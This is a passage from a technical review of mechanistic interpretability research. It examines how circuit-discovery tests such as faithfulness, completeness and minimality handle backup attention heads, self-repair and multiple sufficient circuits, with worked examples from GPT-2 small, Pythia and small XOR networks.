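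Other heads also changed after the knockout. Head 7 of layer 10, a negative name mover, went from lowering the logit difference to raising it, and some S-inhibition heads began to influence the logits directly.

Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found a larger loss. The logit difference fell 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29. They used zero ablation on prompts from a single template, whereas Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on 15 templates, so the two percentages measure different things. Gong and colleagues also ablated the backups, which gave a more informative result.

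| Heads ablated | Sum of the losses when ablated one at a time | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks unimportant while the other is present. Removing both has 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of removing a random set of the same size are roughly additive. Even so, about half of the logit difference (1.27 of 2.57) remains without any of the 11 heads, so something besides the documented backups also supports the behavior.

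Gong and colleagues also scaled the name movers' output down in four equal steps, and the size of the backups' output grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its normal value. These nearly equal increases fit the constant coupling that Ahmad and colleagues proposed better than a switch that turns on when the name movers fail.

### Comparing the circuit and the model after the same removal

The 13-head circuit without the backups passes the faithfulness test, so Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter one. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs, and let M∖K be the full model M with the set K ablated. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of C,

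|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

A complete circuit matches the model when both are intact and when both have lost the same parts. In the Nobel example, where head P and its backup B both copy the word for neuron U, the circuit {U, P} works on its own. But it is incomplete, because if a researcher ablates P in both the circuit and the full network, the circuit has only U and fails, while the network still has U and B and works.

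A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues instead drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes such as all the name movers, and searched greedily for subsets with large gaps, adding one head at a time from a random draw of ten. The random subsets and the classes gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. One of its subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, a mixture that Wang and colleagues could not interpret.

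The 13-head circuit failed more easily than the 26-head circuit, showing large gaps even when the tests removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. Under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly. Adding the backup heads fixed the failures that the easier tests find, but the 26 heads still leave out some components the model can fall back on.

How much a good completeness score means therefore depends on the choice of subsets. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports completeness with whole classes as K, a test that the 26-head IOI circuit passed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applies the same criterion to a Llama-7B circuit that tracks entities in a text. After random groups were removed, accuracy averaged 0.11 in the full model and 0 in the circuit, and the paper concludes that other heads also take part in the task. The gap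 is small partly because the removals nearly broke the full model too.

### Why a backup passes the minimality test

A circuit could pass the completeness test by including the whole model, so Wang and colleagues added a test for unneeded members. A circuit is minimal if every component v in it has some set K of other members for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The researcher may remove a set K of other components before testing whether v matters. A backup passes this test when K contains the name movers, but would fail if K had to be empty, because the name movers would hide its effect. With the three name movers ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 2.11. Ablating six of the backups one after another lowered it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. The largest single fall, 0.42, came from the head that Wang and colleagues describe as copying "John", which suggests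 that their account of its role is incomplete.

The other two backups barely pass. With all the name movers and negative heads ablated, removing either one changed the logit difference by 0.04, about 1 percent of the full model's value. The test counts changes in either direction, so the third name mover passed even though ablating it after the other two raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. A head that passes makes a difference when some set of other heads is removed, but it may hurt the answer.

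If a behavior is monotonic and either works or fails, the two tests together identify exactly the components that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set.

- Suppose a circuit lacks a component v that belongs to a minimal sufficient set S. Ablate every member of the circuit that is outside S. The full model still contains S and works. The circuit now has only members of S, without v, so it fails and is incomplete.
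- Suppose the circuit contains all such components. Whenever the full model survives a removal, some minimal sufficient set has survived, and it lies inside the circuit, so the circuit works too. Whenever the full model fails, the circuit fails as well, because it has no parts that the model lacks. The circuit is complete.
- Suppose removing v turns a working part of the circuit into a failing one. That working part contains a minimal sufficient set, and v must be in it. The minimality test therefore rejects components that belong to no minimal sufficient set.

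In the Nobel example, only the circuit {U, P, B} passes both tests. In the example with ten equal contributions, only the circuit containing all ten components does. The correspondence is only approximate for the IOI circuit because it contains heads that work against the answer.

### Removing the whole circuit

Later studies often use the word "completeness" for a test that needs a single removal. The researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and checks whether the task breaks. Chen and colleagues adopt it because too small a sample of subsets can make the original test unreliable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives it as

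completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the task score and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it does as much damage as removing everything. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a "kill" score that runs the other way, with 1 for a removal as damaging as replacing every candidate component. It also removes the same circuit while the model does other tasks, to see whether the damage is specific.

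The removal test is the case of the original test in which K is the whole circuit. F(C∖K) is then the score with everything ablated, and F(M∖K) is the score of the model without the circuit. When K is empty, the comparison is ordinary faithfulness. Faithfulness and the removal score therefore cover two of the 67 million comparisons that the 26-head circuit would require, and both can miss a backup.

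| Circuit | Works alone? | Does removing it break the behavior? | Matches the full network under every removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P} | no | no | no |
| {U} | no | yes | no |
| {P, B} | no | yes | no |
| {U, P} | yes | yes | no |
| {U, P, B} | yes | yes | yes |

The removal test misses a backup that depends on a part of the circuit the researcher also removes. For the circuit {U, P}, removing both components leaves B without the neuron that uses its output, so the behavior breaks and the test does not detect that B is missing. The original test detects the missing backup when the researcher ablates P alone. If there were no U and either head could produce the answer directly, removing {P} would leave B working, and both tests would show that the circuit is incomplete.

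In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads feed both the name movers and the backups, and ablating all four inside the circuit lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0.24. A circuit that contains these heads could do well on the removal test even if it includes no backups.

The same doubt applies to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0 percent for 69 of 75 circuits in Pythia models and to 0.44 percent for the other six. These results are strong evidence that the models depend on the removed parts, since the rest of the model cannot do the task. But they give little information about how many alternative routes run through those parts.

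### Searching again after the removal

A more direct way to look for a backup circuit is to remove the first circuit and search what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, 2026) tried this with sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", where it should be a thing or event. They scored a model by the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of more than 400 nouns for inanimate things. They used the averaged gradient ranking to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and for each model took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 percent of the difference in score between the two sentences.

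Reproducing the behavior took far more edges than breaking it did. Qwen 3 4B needed 12,017 edges to reproduce it, 1.74 percent of its total, and the other three models needed 7 to 13 percent of theirs. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056 in all four models. Punzo and colleagues also ablated other sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, including 100 random draws per model, and faithfulness never fell below 0.58.

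They then deleted the whole circuit and ran the search again on the remaining edges. No circuit of any size in the new search scored above 0.0005. When they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best new circuit scored between 0.016 and 0.056. They conclude that no strong, compact backup circuit exists within their setup.

The evidence for that conclusion comes almost entirely from the removal itself. If a behavior is monotonic and the remaining edges together cannot support it, no subset of them can either, so the second search adds little. In GPT-2 small, the model without its top 20 edges scored 0.014, and the best circuit in the remainder scored 0.024. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-scoring edges. A backup that reads this layer's output would stop working along with the main circuit, just as B stops working without U. Testing for such a backup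 would require ablating a few late components while leaving the shared early ones in place.

Punzo and colleagues also note that finding a backup could require a different search objective, different sentences, or a much larger set of edges than a compact circuit. Their results cover only the sentence pairs on which each model already chose correctly, 45 to 50 percent of the 9,532 pairs. They searched using 500 of the clearest.

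### Noising, denoising and three kinds of gate

Chen and colleagues look for redundancy by comparing two interventions on single edges, without removing whole circuits. Noising is a resample ablation that replaces one edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one edge's original value.

The two interventions find different edges because components combine their inputs in different ways. Chen and colleagues distinguish OR gates, where any one input is enough; ADDER gates, where the inputs sum; and AND gates, where the receiving component works only if all its inputs are present.

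Their toy circuit has all three. B1 works if A1 and A2 both work, B2 works if A3 or A4 works, and the output C is B1 + B2. If every working signal is 1 and every corrupted signal is 0, the output is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Edge | Output after noising this edge (2 before) | Output after denoising this edge (0 before) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → B1 | 1 | 0 | AND |
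| A2 → B1 | 1 | 0 | AND |
| A3 → B2 | 2 | 1 | OR |
| A4 → B2 | 2 | 1 | OR |
| B1 → C | 1 | 1 | ADDER |
| B2 → C | 1 | 1 | ADDER |

Noising A3 → B2 changes nothing because A4 still supplies B2. Denoising A1 → B1 changes nothing because A2 is still corrupted. Researchers can therefore classify edges by applying both interventions. Edges that have an effect only when noised belong to AND gates, those that have an effect only when denoised belong to OR gates, and those that have an effect in both cases belong to ADDER gates.

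According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit here each have five of the six edges, but they omit different ones. A faithful circuit can omit either A3 → B2 or A4 → B2, because B2 needs only one input. A complete circuit must include both of those edges to pass the removal test, because B2 would keep working if either edge remained in the model. It can omit either A1 → B1 or A2 → B1, because removing the other is enough to disable B1.

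This argument depends on judging each gate separately, by whether B1 and B2 still work. The removal test is much easier to pass if we look only at the output C, because removing just B1 → C and B2 → C reduces C to 0. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their general analysis by assuming that every receiver connects directly to the output, but B1 and B2 do not in the toy circuit. Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires all six edges.

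Most search methods use noising, which is why they kept only one of the heads P and B in the Nobel example, or neither when they used a plain gradient. Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in all three kinds of search and tested them in GPT-2 small on IOI, on completing a phrase like "from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and on grammatical agreement. At matched sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuits hurt task performance more than removing the noising-only circuits did. The difference was largest for the gradient method.

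The combined search's circuits also varied less from run to run. Each search was run with 30 random seeds, and variation was measured by counting the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 5,000-edge IOI circuits, noising alone gave more differences than the combined search, by about 510 edges with learned masks and about 127 with greedy removal. This is expected if noising-only searches pick an arbitrary member of each OR gate.

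When run alone, the combined circuits did about as well as the noising-only circuits, except with the gradient method, where they did much better. Denoising-only circuits did worst. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without a clear gain in faithfulness, the benefit of their circuits is mostly theoretical.

The labels were checked by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did almost nothing. For ADDER edges, removing a second edge clearly increased the damage. On the IOI task, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The inputs of an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

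The number of OR edges does not yet reliably measure how redundant a model is, because the number of edges of each kind depends on the search method. Greedy removal found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, while learned masks found mostly ADDER edges. The labeling also relies on the noising and denoising circuits having the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit omits, and the procedure mislabels them as AND edges.

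Denoising also misses some backups involved in self-repair. It finds A3 and A4 because both send a useful signal on the original prompt, but a backup that writes nothing useful until another head fails has no useful activation to paste in.

### Measuring a component before and after the others are gone

To find such a backup, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate twice. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and ablates each candidate u in the intact model and again in the model without S. If z stands for the logits and the subscript lists what the researcher has ablated, the two effects are

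δ_u = z_0 − z_{u}

δ_{u|S} = z_S − z_{S ∪ {u}}

and the conditional co-ablation score is

score(u) = E(δ_{u|S}) − E(δ_u)

E is the variance of the change in the logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Subtracting a component's effect in the intact model separates components that become important when others are removed from those that were already important. Each of the ten equal components adds 1 to the score whatever else is missing, so the difference is zero, while for a backup it is positive.

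Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score that looks at each component separately in the intact model. Their example has a primary path that supplies an answer signal, a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both of which are active. The output is

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the primary path works and 0 if it does not. In the intact model q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b does. Ablating b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula. The activation, the gradient and the ablation effect are thus identical for the two components. After a researcher removes the primary path, the output is b, and ablating b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

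In this proof, b has the same activation before and after the removal. A second copy that is always active can therefore also produce a high score, so a high score alone does not prove self-repair.

On the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the researchers used the score to rank the 141 heads outside the primary set of three name movers, then checked the ranking against the eight documented backups. The score had an AUC of 0.941, meaning it ranked a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time. The best conventional attribution method on the intact model, a gradient method, reached 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time reached 0.603. The result was specific to removing the name movers. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average AUC was about 0.40.

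A ranking with a high AUC can still place many heads that aren't documented backups near the top. The eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 included about six. Some of the other high-ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cutoff excluded.

The proof also leaves room for some measurements on the intact model to identify backups. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention from the final token to "Mary" gave 0.96. Both rankings use information that the proof excludes, either a head's relation to the name movers or knowledge of the task. The eight real backups are also partly active in the intact model, where together they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference.

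Gong and colleagues then tested whether adding the top eight heads makes an incomplete circuit respond like the full model. They ablated the name movers in both the full model and the circuit, measured how far the logit difference dropped in each, and used the gap between the two drops as the measure of the circuit's incompleteness.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
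| With 8 random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the 8 documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the 8 heads that conditional co-ablation ranks highest | 0.24 |
| With the 8 heads that have the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

The selected heads halve the gap and do better than the documented backups. This is a much weaker test than the one Wang and colleagues proposed, because it uses a single choice of K, the name movers, and compares the falls instead of the scores. Incompleteness is also a poor guide to which heads are the backups. In the last row, ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their intact effect, gives the lowest incompleteness but identifies the documented backups much less well, with an AUC of 0.758.

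The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. No other model or task has a documented list of backups, so the researchers estimated each head's repair instead. They ablated a primary set, held one other head at its intact output so that it could not respond, and counted the further loss as that head's repair. Across 12 test cases, formed from four kinds of primary set and three prompt templates, the score's rank correlation with this measure averaged 0.123. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but it averaged only 0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. The score contains some information about repair, but too little to identify the heads responsible.

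In eight other models, they ablated the four main induction heads together with ten more heads that the score had selected. In every model, this did more damage on repeated sequences than adding ten random heads. Choosing the heads with the largest individual ablation effects did even more damage in three of the eight, and a gradient method did slightly better on average.

Conditional co-ablation also depends on a primary set that someone has already identified. Recovery was about as good with one or two of the name movers as with all three, but adding four unrelated heads to the set lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.74.

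## When many different sets are each sufficient

A search for a sufficient set stops once it has found one. In the Nobel example, the search returns either {U, P} or {U, B}, and finding one does not reveal the other. Ablating P first would expose B, but a researcher would have reason to try this only if they already suspected that something stands in for P. A cruder method that doesn't require this suspicion is to repeat the search many times, each time changing something that should not matter, and compare the sets it returns.

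### Repeating the search

To look for a different sufficient set, the researcher can change something in the search and run it again. What to change depends on the method. A learned mask starts from random values, so a new seed is enough. Greedy removal is deterministic, but the order in which it tries the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the researcher can shuffle it. A gradient ranking depends on the prompts, so the researcher can change the names in them while keeping the task the same. If the searches keep returning similar sets, the researcher can add a penalty for every component that appeared in an earlier set.

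The overlap ratio of a collection of sets is the number of components that appear in every set divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 if all the sets are identical and 0 if no component appears in all of them. For example, {U, P} and {U, B} share one component and together contain three, so their ratio is 1/3.

For a monotonic behavior, the size of the intersection of the sufficient sets found is an upper bound on the number of individually necessary components, because every sufficient set contains all of them. The intersection may also contain other components that another search would eliminate. The size of the union is a lower bound on the number of components that belong to some minimal sufficient set, provided that the sets found are themselves minimal. If they are not, unneeded components can inflate the count.

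### Two edge sets for indirect object identification

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, applied this method to GPT-2 small. They started from DiscoGP, a learned-mask search that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, had introduced. DiscoGP gives every edge e a trainable number l_e, and the sigmoid of that number, σ(l_e), acts as the chance of keeping the edge. Besides the usual penalties for wrong answers and for the number of edges kept, it has a third, for any skill at the task in the edges left over. Chen, Jin and colleagues added a fourth:

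overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

E is the set of all edges, and R is the set that an earlier search found. The new search penalizes keeping an edge from R more than keeping one outside R.

The searches use zero ablation. Yu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that mean and resample ablation leave traces of the original input, so the parts a circuit supposedly does without can help it pass the test. They found that well-known circuits fell to nearly random performance when everything else was set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues call a set that passes this harsher test a "sheaf". Their score for the IOI task is lenient, however, because a prompt counts as correct if the right name gets even a slightly higher probability than the wrong one, and guessing gives 50 percent.

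| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the set alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the set | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Sets A and B share 96 of the 2,351 edges they cover together, or 4.1 percent, which the paper describes as close to chance. The percentages in the table imply that the graph has about 32,500 candidate edges, counting the inputs to a head's query, key and value separately. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so A and B share about twice as many as chance predicts.

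How different the sets look also depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. Neither set is small by node count, since set A touches 67.7 percent of the graph's nodes and set B touches 73.0 percent. Their overlap ratio in nodes is 64.2 percent. As Chen, Jin and colleagues point out, the search penalizes edges and not nodes, so the two sets mostly connect the same nodes in different ways.

The same procedure found two sets for each of eight other tasks, most of them about grammatical agreement and one about naming parameters in Python documentation. Accuracies ranged from 91.3 to 100 percent and overlap ratios from 5.1 to 11.0 percent. Without the penalty, the sets found by two searches with different seeds overlapped by 18.5 to 26.4 percent across the nine tasks. Chen, Jin and colleagues warn that someone who runs only a few seeds could mistake a 20 percent overlap for stability.

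### Twenty sets

They then ran twenty searches per task, with and without the penalty. The table follows the IOI results as the sets accumulate.

| Number of sets | Shared by all, new seeds only | Covered together, new seeds only | Shared by all, with penalty | Covered together, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 897 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 3 | 128 | 2,183 | 105 | 2,240 |
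| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 11 | 7,382 |

With the penalty, the twenty sets average 929 edges and 99.6 percent accuracy. They share 11 edges and together cover 7,382, almost a quarter of the graph. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that more searching does not converge on a common core. This counts against what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that a unique or nearly unique mechanism carries out each function.

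The falling overlap ratio is weak evidence for this, because adding a set can only shrink the shared part and enlarge the combined part. An edge that appears in nine searches out of ten has a 12 percent chance of appearing in all twenty. Random sets are a better comparison. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would cover about 14,300 edges, and almost certainly no edge would appear in all twenty. The real sets cover half as many edges, so the searches keep selecting from a common pool even when they penalize reuse.

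The 11 edges that all twenty sets share are also enough, on their own, for more than 90 percent accuracy. The 900 or so other edges in each set add the last few points of accuracy or do nothing. At a tolerance of 10 percentage points, none of the twenty sets is minimal, and together they are evidence for one compact set. They count as different solutions only if the tolerance is tight.

Other search methods also give varying results. Shuffling the order of heads in ACDC, the greedy method, produced IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges under resample ablation, with 174 edges in every circuit and 608 in at least one. Under zero ablation the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 in every circuit and 6,951 in at least one. A plain gradient ranking selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed. With a learned mask from an earlier study, the overlap between circuits depended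 on the training objective. The least similar pair overlapped by 34 percent when the circuit had to match all the full model's next-token probabilities, and by 6.4 percent when it only had to get the task right. Chen, Jin and colleagues regard the higher figure as a false stability that comes from keeping edges irrelevant to the task. The higher overlap could also arise because a stricter definition of the behavior leaves fewer sufficient sets, as it did for the ten equal components.

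### Why the model fails without set A

Only 96 of set B's 1,289 edges are also in set A. Removing A leaves the other 1,193 in the model, yet accuracy falls to 46.2 percent, slightly worse than guessing. If B were an independent second mechanism, it should have preserved the model's performance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or some of the thousands of other remaining edges interfere with it.

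The 46 percent figure is partly a result of how the search works. DiscoGP's third penalty measures how far the leftover model's answers are from a uniform distribution over the possible answers, so training pushes the leftover model toward chance. Yu and colleagues included this penalty to make the search find every part that the task uses. A figure near 50 percent mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty as intended.

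The same penalty forces the sets to overlap. If a behavior is monotonic, every sufficient set shares at least one edge with every blocking set. Two sets that each work alone and each break the model when removed must therefore share some edges that the behavior cannot easily do without, however heavy the overlap penalty.

The experiments support the explanation that the shared edges matter. When Chen, Jin and colleagues deleted three of the 11 edges from the sets they had found, average accuracy dropped to 52.3 percent. When they excluded the three edges from the search, it found no set with more than 80 percent accuracy on the full IOI task.

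### The three-edge set

They arrived at these three edges by testing every subset of the 11 for the smallest one that still worked. The edges form a single chain:

1. from the input to the first MLP layer
2. from that layer to the value input of head 7 in layer 10
3. from that head to the output

Run alone, the chain reaches 86.7 percent accuracy. The researchers also removed its edges from the full model and left everything else running.

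| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

None of the three edges is individually necessary, although all twenty sets contain all three, because the full model without any one of them is still a sufficient set, though a very large one. The searches were for small sets, so the edges shared by all the sets they found are those needed for a small set to be sufficient. Removing the edges two at a time shows that each pair of these edges is a blocking set.

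In a chain, it is hard to explain why removing a second edge causes a sharp drop, since cutting any one edge already stops everything that flows along the chain. Once the edge from head 7 to the output is gone, the edge into the head can matter only through the head's influence on the MLP layer above it and on the last layer. Yet cutting that edge as well causes a further 68-point drop. The paper's main text describes these as removals within the three-edge set, but a single cut in that set would leave no path from input to output. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

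Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that all three edges can be removed together if the task is split in two. In half of the IOI sentences the correct name comes first, as in "Mary and John … John gave", and in the other half it comes second. They searched each half separately with the three edges excluded, and found accurate sets with fewer than 3.5 percent of the edges. But within each half the answer is always the name in the same position, so a set could succeed by copying the first name, or the second, without working out which name repeats. That would be an easier task, so these sets do not show that the model can do the original one without the three edges.

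Two of the paper's results together imply that edges can interfere, so that adding edges to a working set breaks it. The full model without the three edges scores 31.2 percent on an equal mix of the two halves, so it scores no better than that on at least one of them. The accurate set for that half contains only edges that the damaged model still has. A small part of the remaining network therefore succeeds on those sentences, although the remaining network as a whole fails on them. This gives both explanations for the failure without set A some support.

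The head in the chain raises a further doubt, because it is the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. Here it is the only route to the output, yet the set still gives "Mary" the higher score on most prompts. A plausible explanation, again an inference, is that zero ablation made the head's attention uniform. The set has no edges into the head's query or key, so its attention scores are all equal and cannot depend on the words. Each of the 14 tokens in the prompt about Mary and John would then get a weight of 1/14. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so if the head still lowers the score of whatever it attends to, it lowers "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. The head's attention weights during the three-edge run would confirm or refute this.

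If this explanation is right, the three edges solve the task by counting names, using a head that normally works against the correct answer. The set would be sufficient but would describe a computation that the intact model does not perform. Zero ablation is strict about leaked information, but it allows such results because it runs components on inputs they never receive in the full network.

### Backups, or mechanisms active all along

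Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish their finding from self-repair. They describe backup name movers and the hydra effect as redundancy that ablation triggers, whereas the sets they found are already active when the model runs normally. They consider it normal for a model to have multiple mechanisms, and see the concept of backups as a patch that preserves the idea of one main mechanism.

Their experiments run each set while every other edge contributes zero, so they show what the set can do in isolation. They do not establish that A and B both support the answer in the intact model, which would require measuring what each contributes there. The head in the three-edge chain suggests that what a component can do in isolation can differ from what it contributes in the intact model. The contrast between backup and active components is also less sharp than it appears, since the backup name movers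 already contribute part of the logit difference before any ablation.

Their theoretical argument does not depend on what the sets do in the intact model. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the score and the answer needs a total of 5. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} have no edge in common and both reach it. As edges multiply, the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of totals one can tell apart, so different sets must end up with nearly the same total. The formal version considers all sets of s edges out of E, each edge contributing at most B to any logit, and sorts their totals into bins of width δ. There are at most

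(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

bins, where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits per prompt. If there are more sets than bins, two sets fall into the same bin, and a stronger version of the inequality guarantees a pair with little overlap. A small difference in logits cannot change the top answer as long as it is less than half the answer's lead.

The argument assumes that edges contribute additively, that the model has no normalization layers, and that dropping edges changes the output roughly in proportion. The last assumption is doubtful when a set leaves out 97 percent of the edges. Two other problems are more serious. First, the proof shows that two sets in the same bin agree with each other, but it assumes that they agree with the full model, and both could be wrong in the same way. Second, the proof needs more sets than bins. It counts each head and each MLP layer as one edge, so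 GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2^156 sets of any one size. The bound on the number of bins is at least 2^D, so with two logits per prompt, the condition fails for 78 prompts or more. The theorem makes it plausible that large additive systems have many solutions, but it does not explain the IOI results.

### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets the same kind of variation in the opposite way. Its 75 Pythia circuits perform a copying task. Each prompt is a string of random words: five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five again. The model should then produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC on prompts made of words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and on a control mixture. They used three new batches of prompts for each condition and model.

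The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger in four of the five models. The models may therefore copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

| Model | Share of a circuit's edges common to all conditions | Accuracy of the common edges alone, relative to the circuit | Gain on the edges' own band | Gain on other bands |
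|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 73.7% | 71% | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 50.7% | 67% | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 36.4% | 53% | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 38.9% | 45% | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 27.2% | 14% | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Edges that seemed specific to one band helped the others almost as much, while the same number of random edges added at most 0.028. The circuits also varied within a band. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three batches, but a circuit from one batch worked equally well on another batch's prompts. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the replacement's target at least 94 percent of the time.

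To check that their test could find different mechanisms, they built a case where two exist. They trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling from a memorized table, depending on a single cue token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall relied on MLP layers. The same procedure then found circuits with an overlap ratio of 0.21 between the two rules, compared with 0.79 between repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule did not contribute to the other.

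Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 percent or more of the accuracy in the four larger models, although the edges common to all five recovered as little as 14 percent. Interchangeable edges would produce this pattern. Suppose a task has ten steps, two edges can each perform any step, and every search keeps one of the two at random. On average, all five searches keep the same edge for fewer than one step. But for every step, one of the two edges must appear in at least three searches, so the edges kept by a majority of searches always form a sufficient set. This task has 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, all of which carry out the same ten steps.

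In the invented case, the majority edges work even though neither edge of any pair is special, so their success in Pythia does not prove that a privileged core exists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* separates three sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal subsets with the same function, and a model with several independent pathways. Its evidence directly supports the first two. Independent pathways remain possible, and testing for them would require targeted ablation of several circuits. A smaller replication on choosing between "is" and "are" also found broad transfer, but both tasks are narrow and all the pretrained models belong to one family.

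A single set can also contain several mechanisms, so neither the number of sufficient sets nor the success of one shows how many mechanisms there are. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, where 1 matches the full model. A circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the box circuit. The same can happen within one task. When circuits were found for two variants of a task, each worked on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs, and in 86 pairs only one of the two did.

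### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every sufficient set instead of sampling. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every subnetwork on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

That number overstates the variety, because they did not require the subnetworks to be minimal. Adding a harmless connection to a working subnetwork gives another that is counted separately. By the same rule, the ten equal components with a threshold of 6 would have 386 sufficient sets, of which only 210 are minimal.

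Interpretation multiplies the number of possible explanations even more. Méloux and colleagues tried to read each neuron in a working subnetwork as a logic gate by splitting its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. Splitting the range at 0.3 makes it an OR gate, and splitting it at 0.7 makes it an AND gate. Each subnetwork had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543, so even a fixed set of components did not determine the explanation.

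Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, although the researchers only examined subnetworks that left out more than 30 percent of the components. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, so these small networks may exaggerate the problem for them. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a larger classifier of handwritten digits, they counted 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

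They leave open whether it matters that several explanations work equally well. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can accept all of them, but someone who wants to know how the network does the task needs a reason to prefer one. The usual reason is that one is smaller. They doubt that a single extra node is enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

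## Which count measures the size of an explanation

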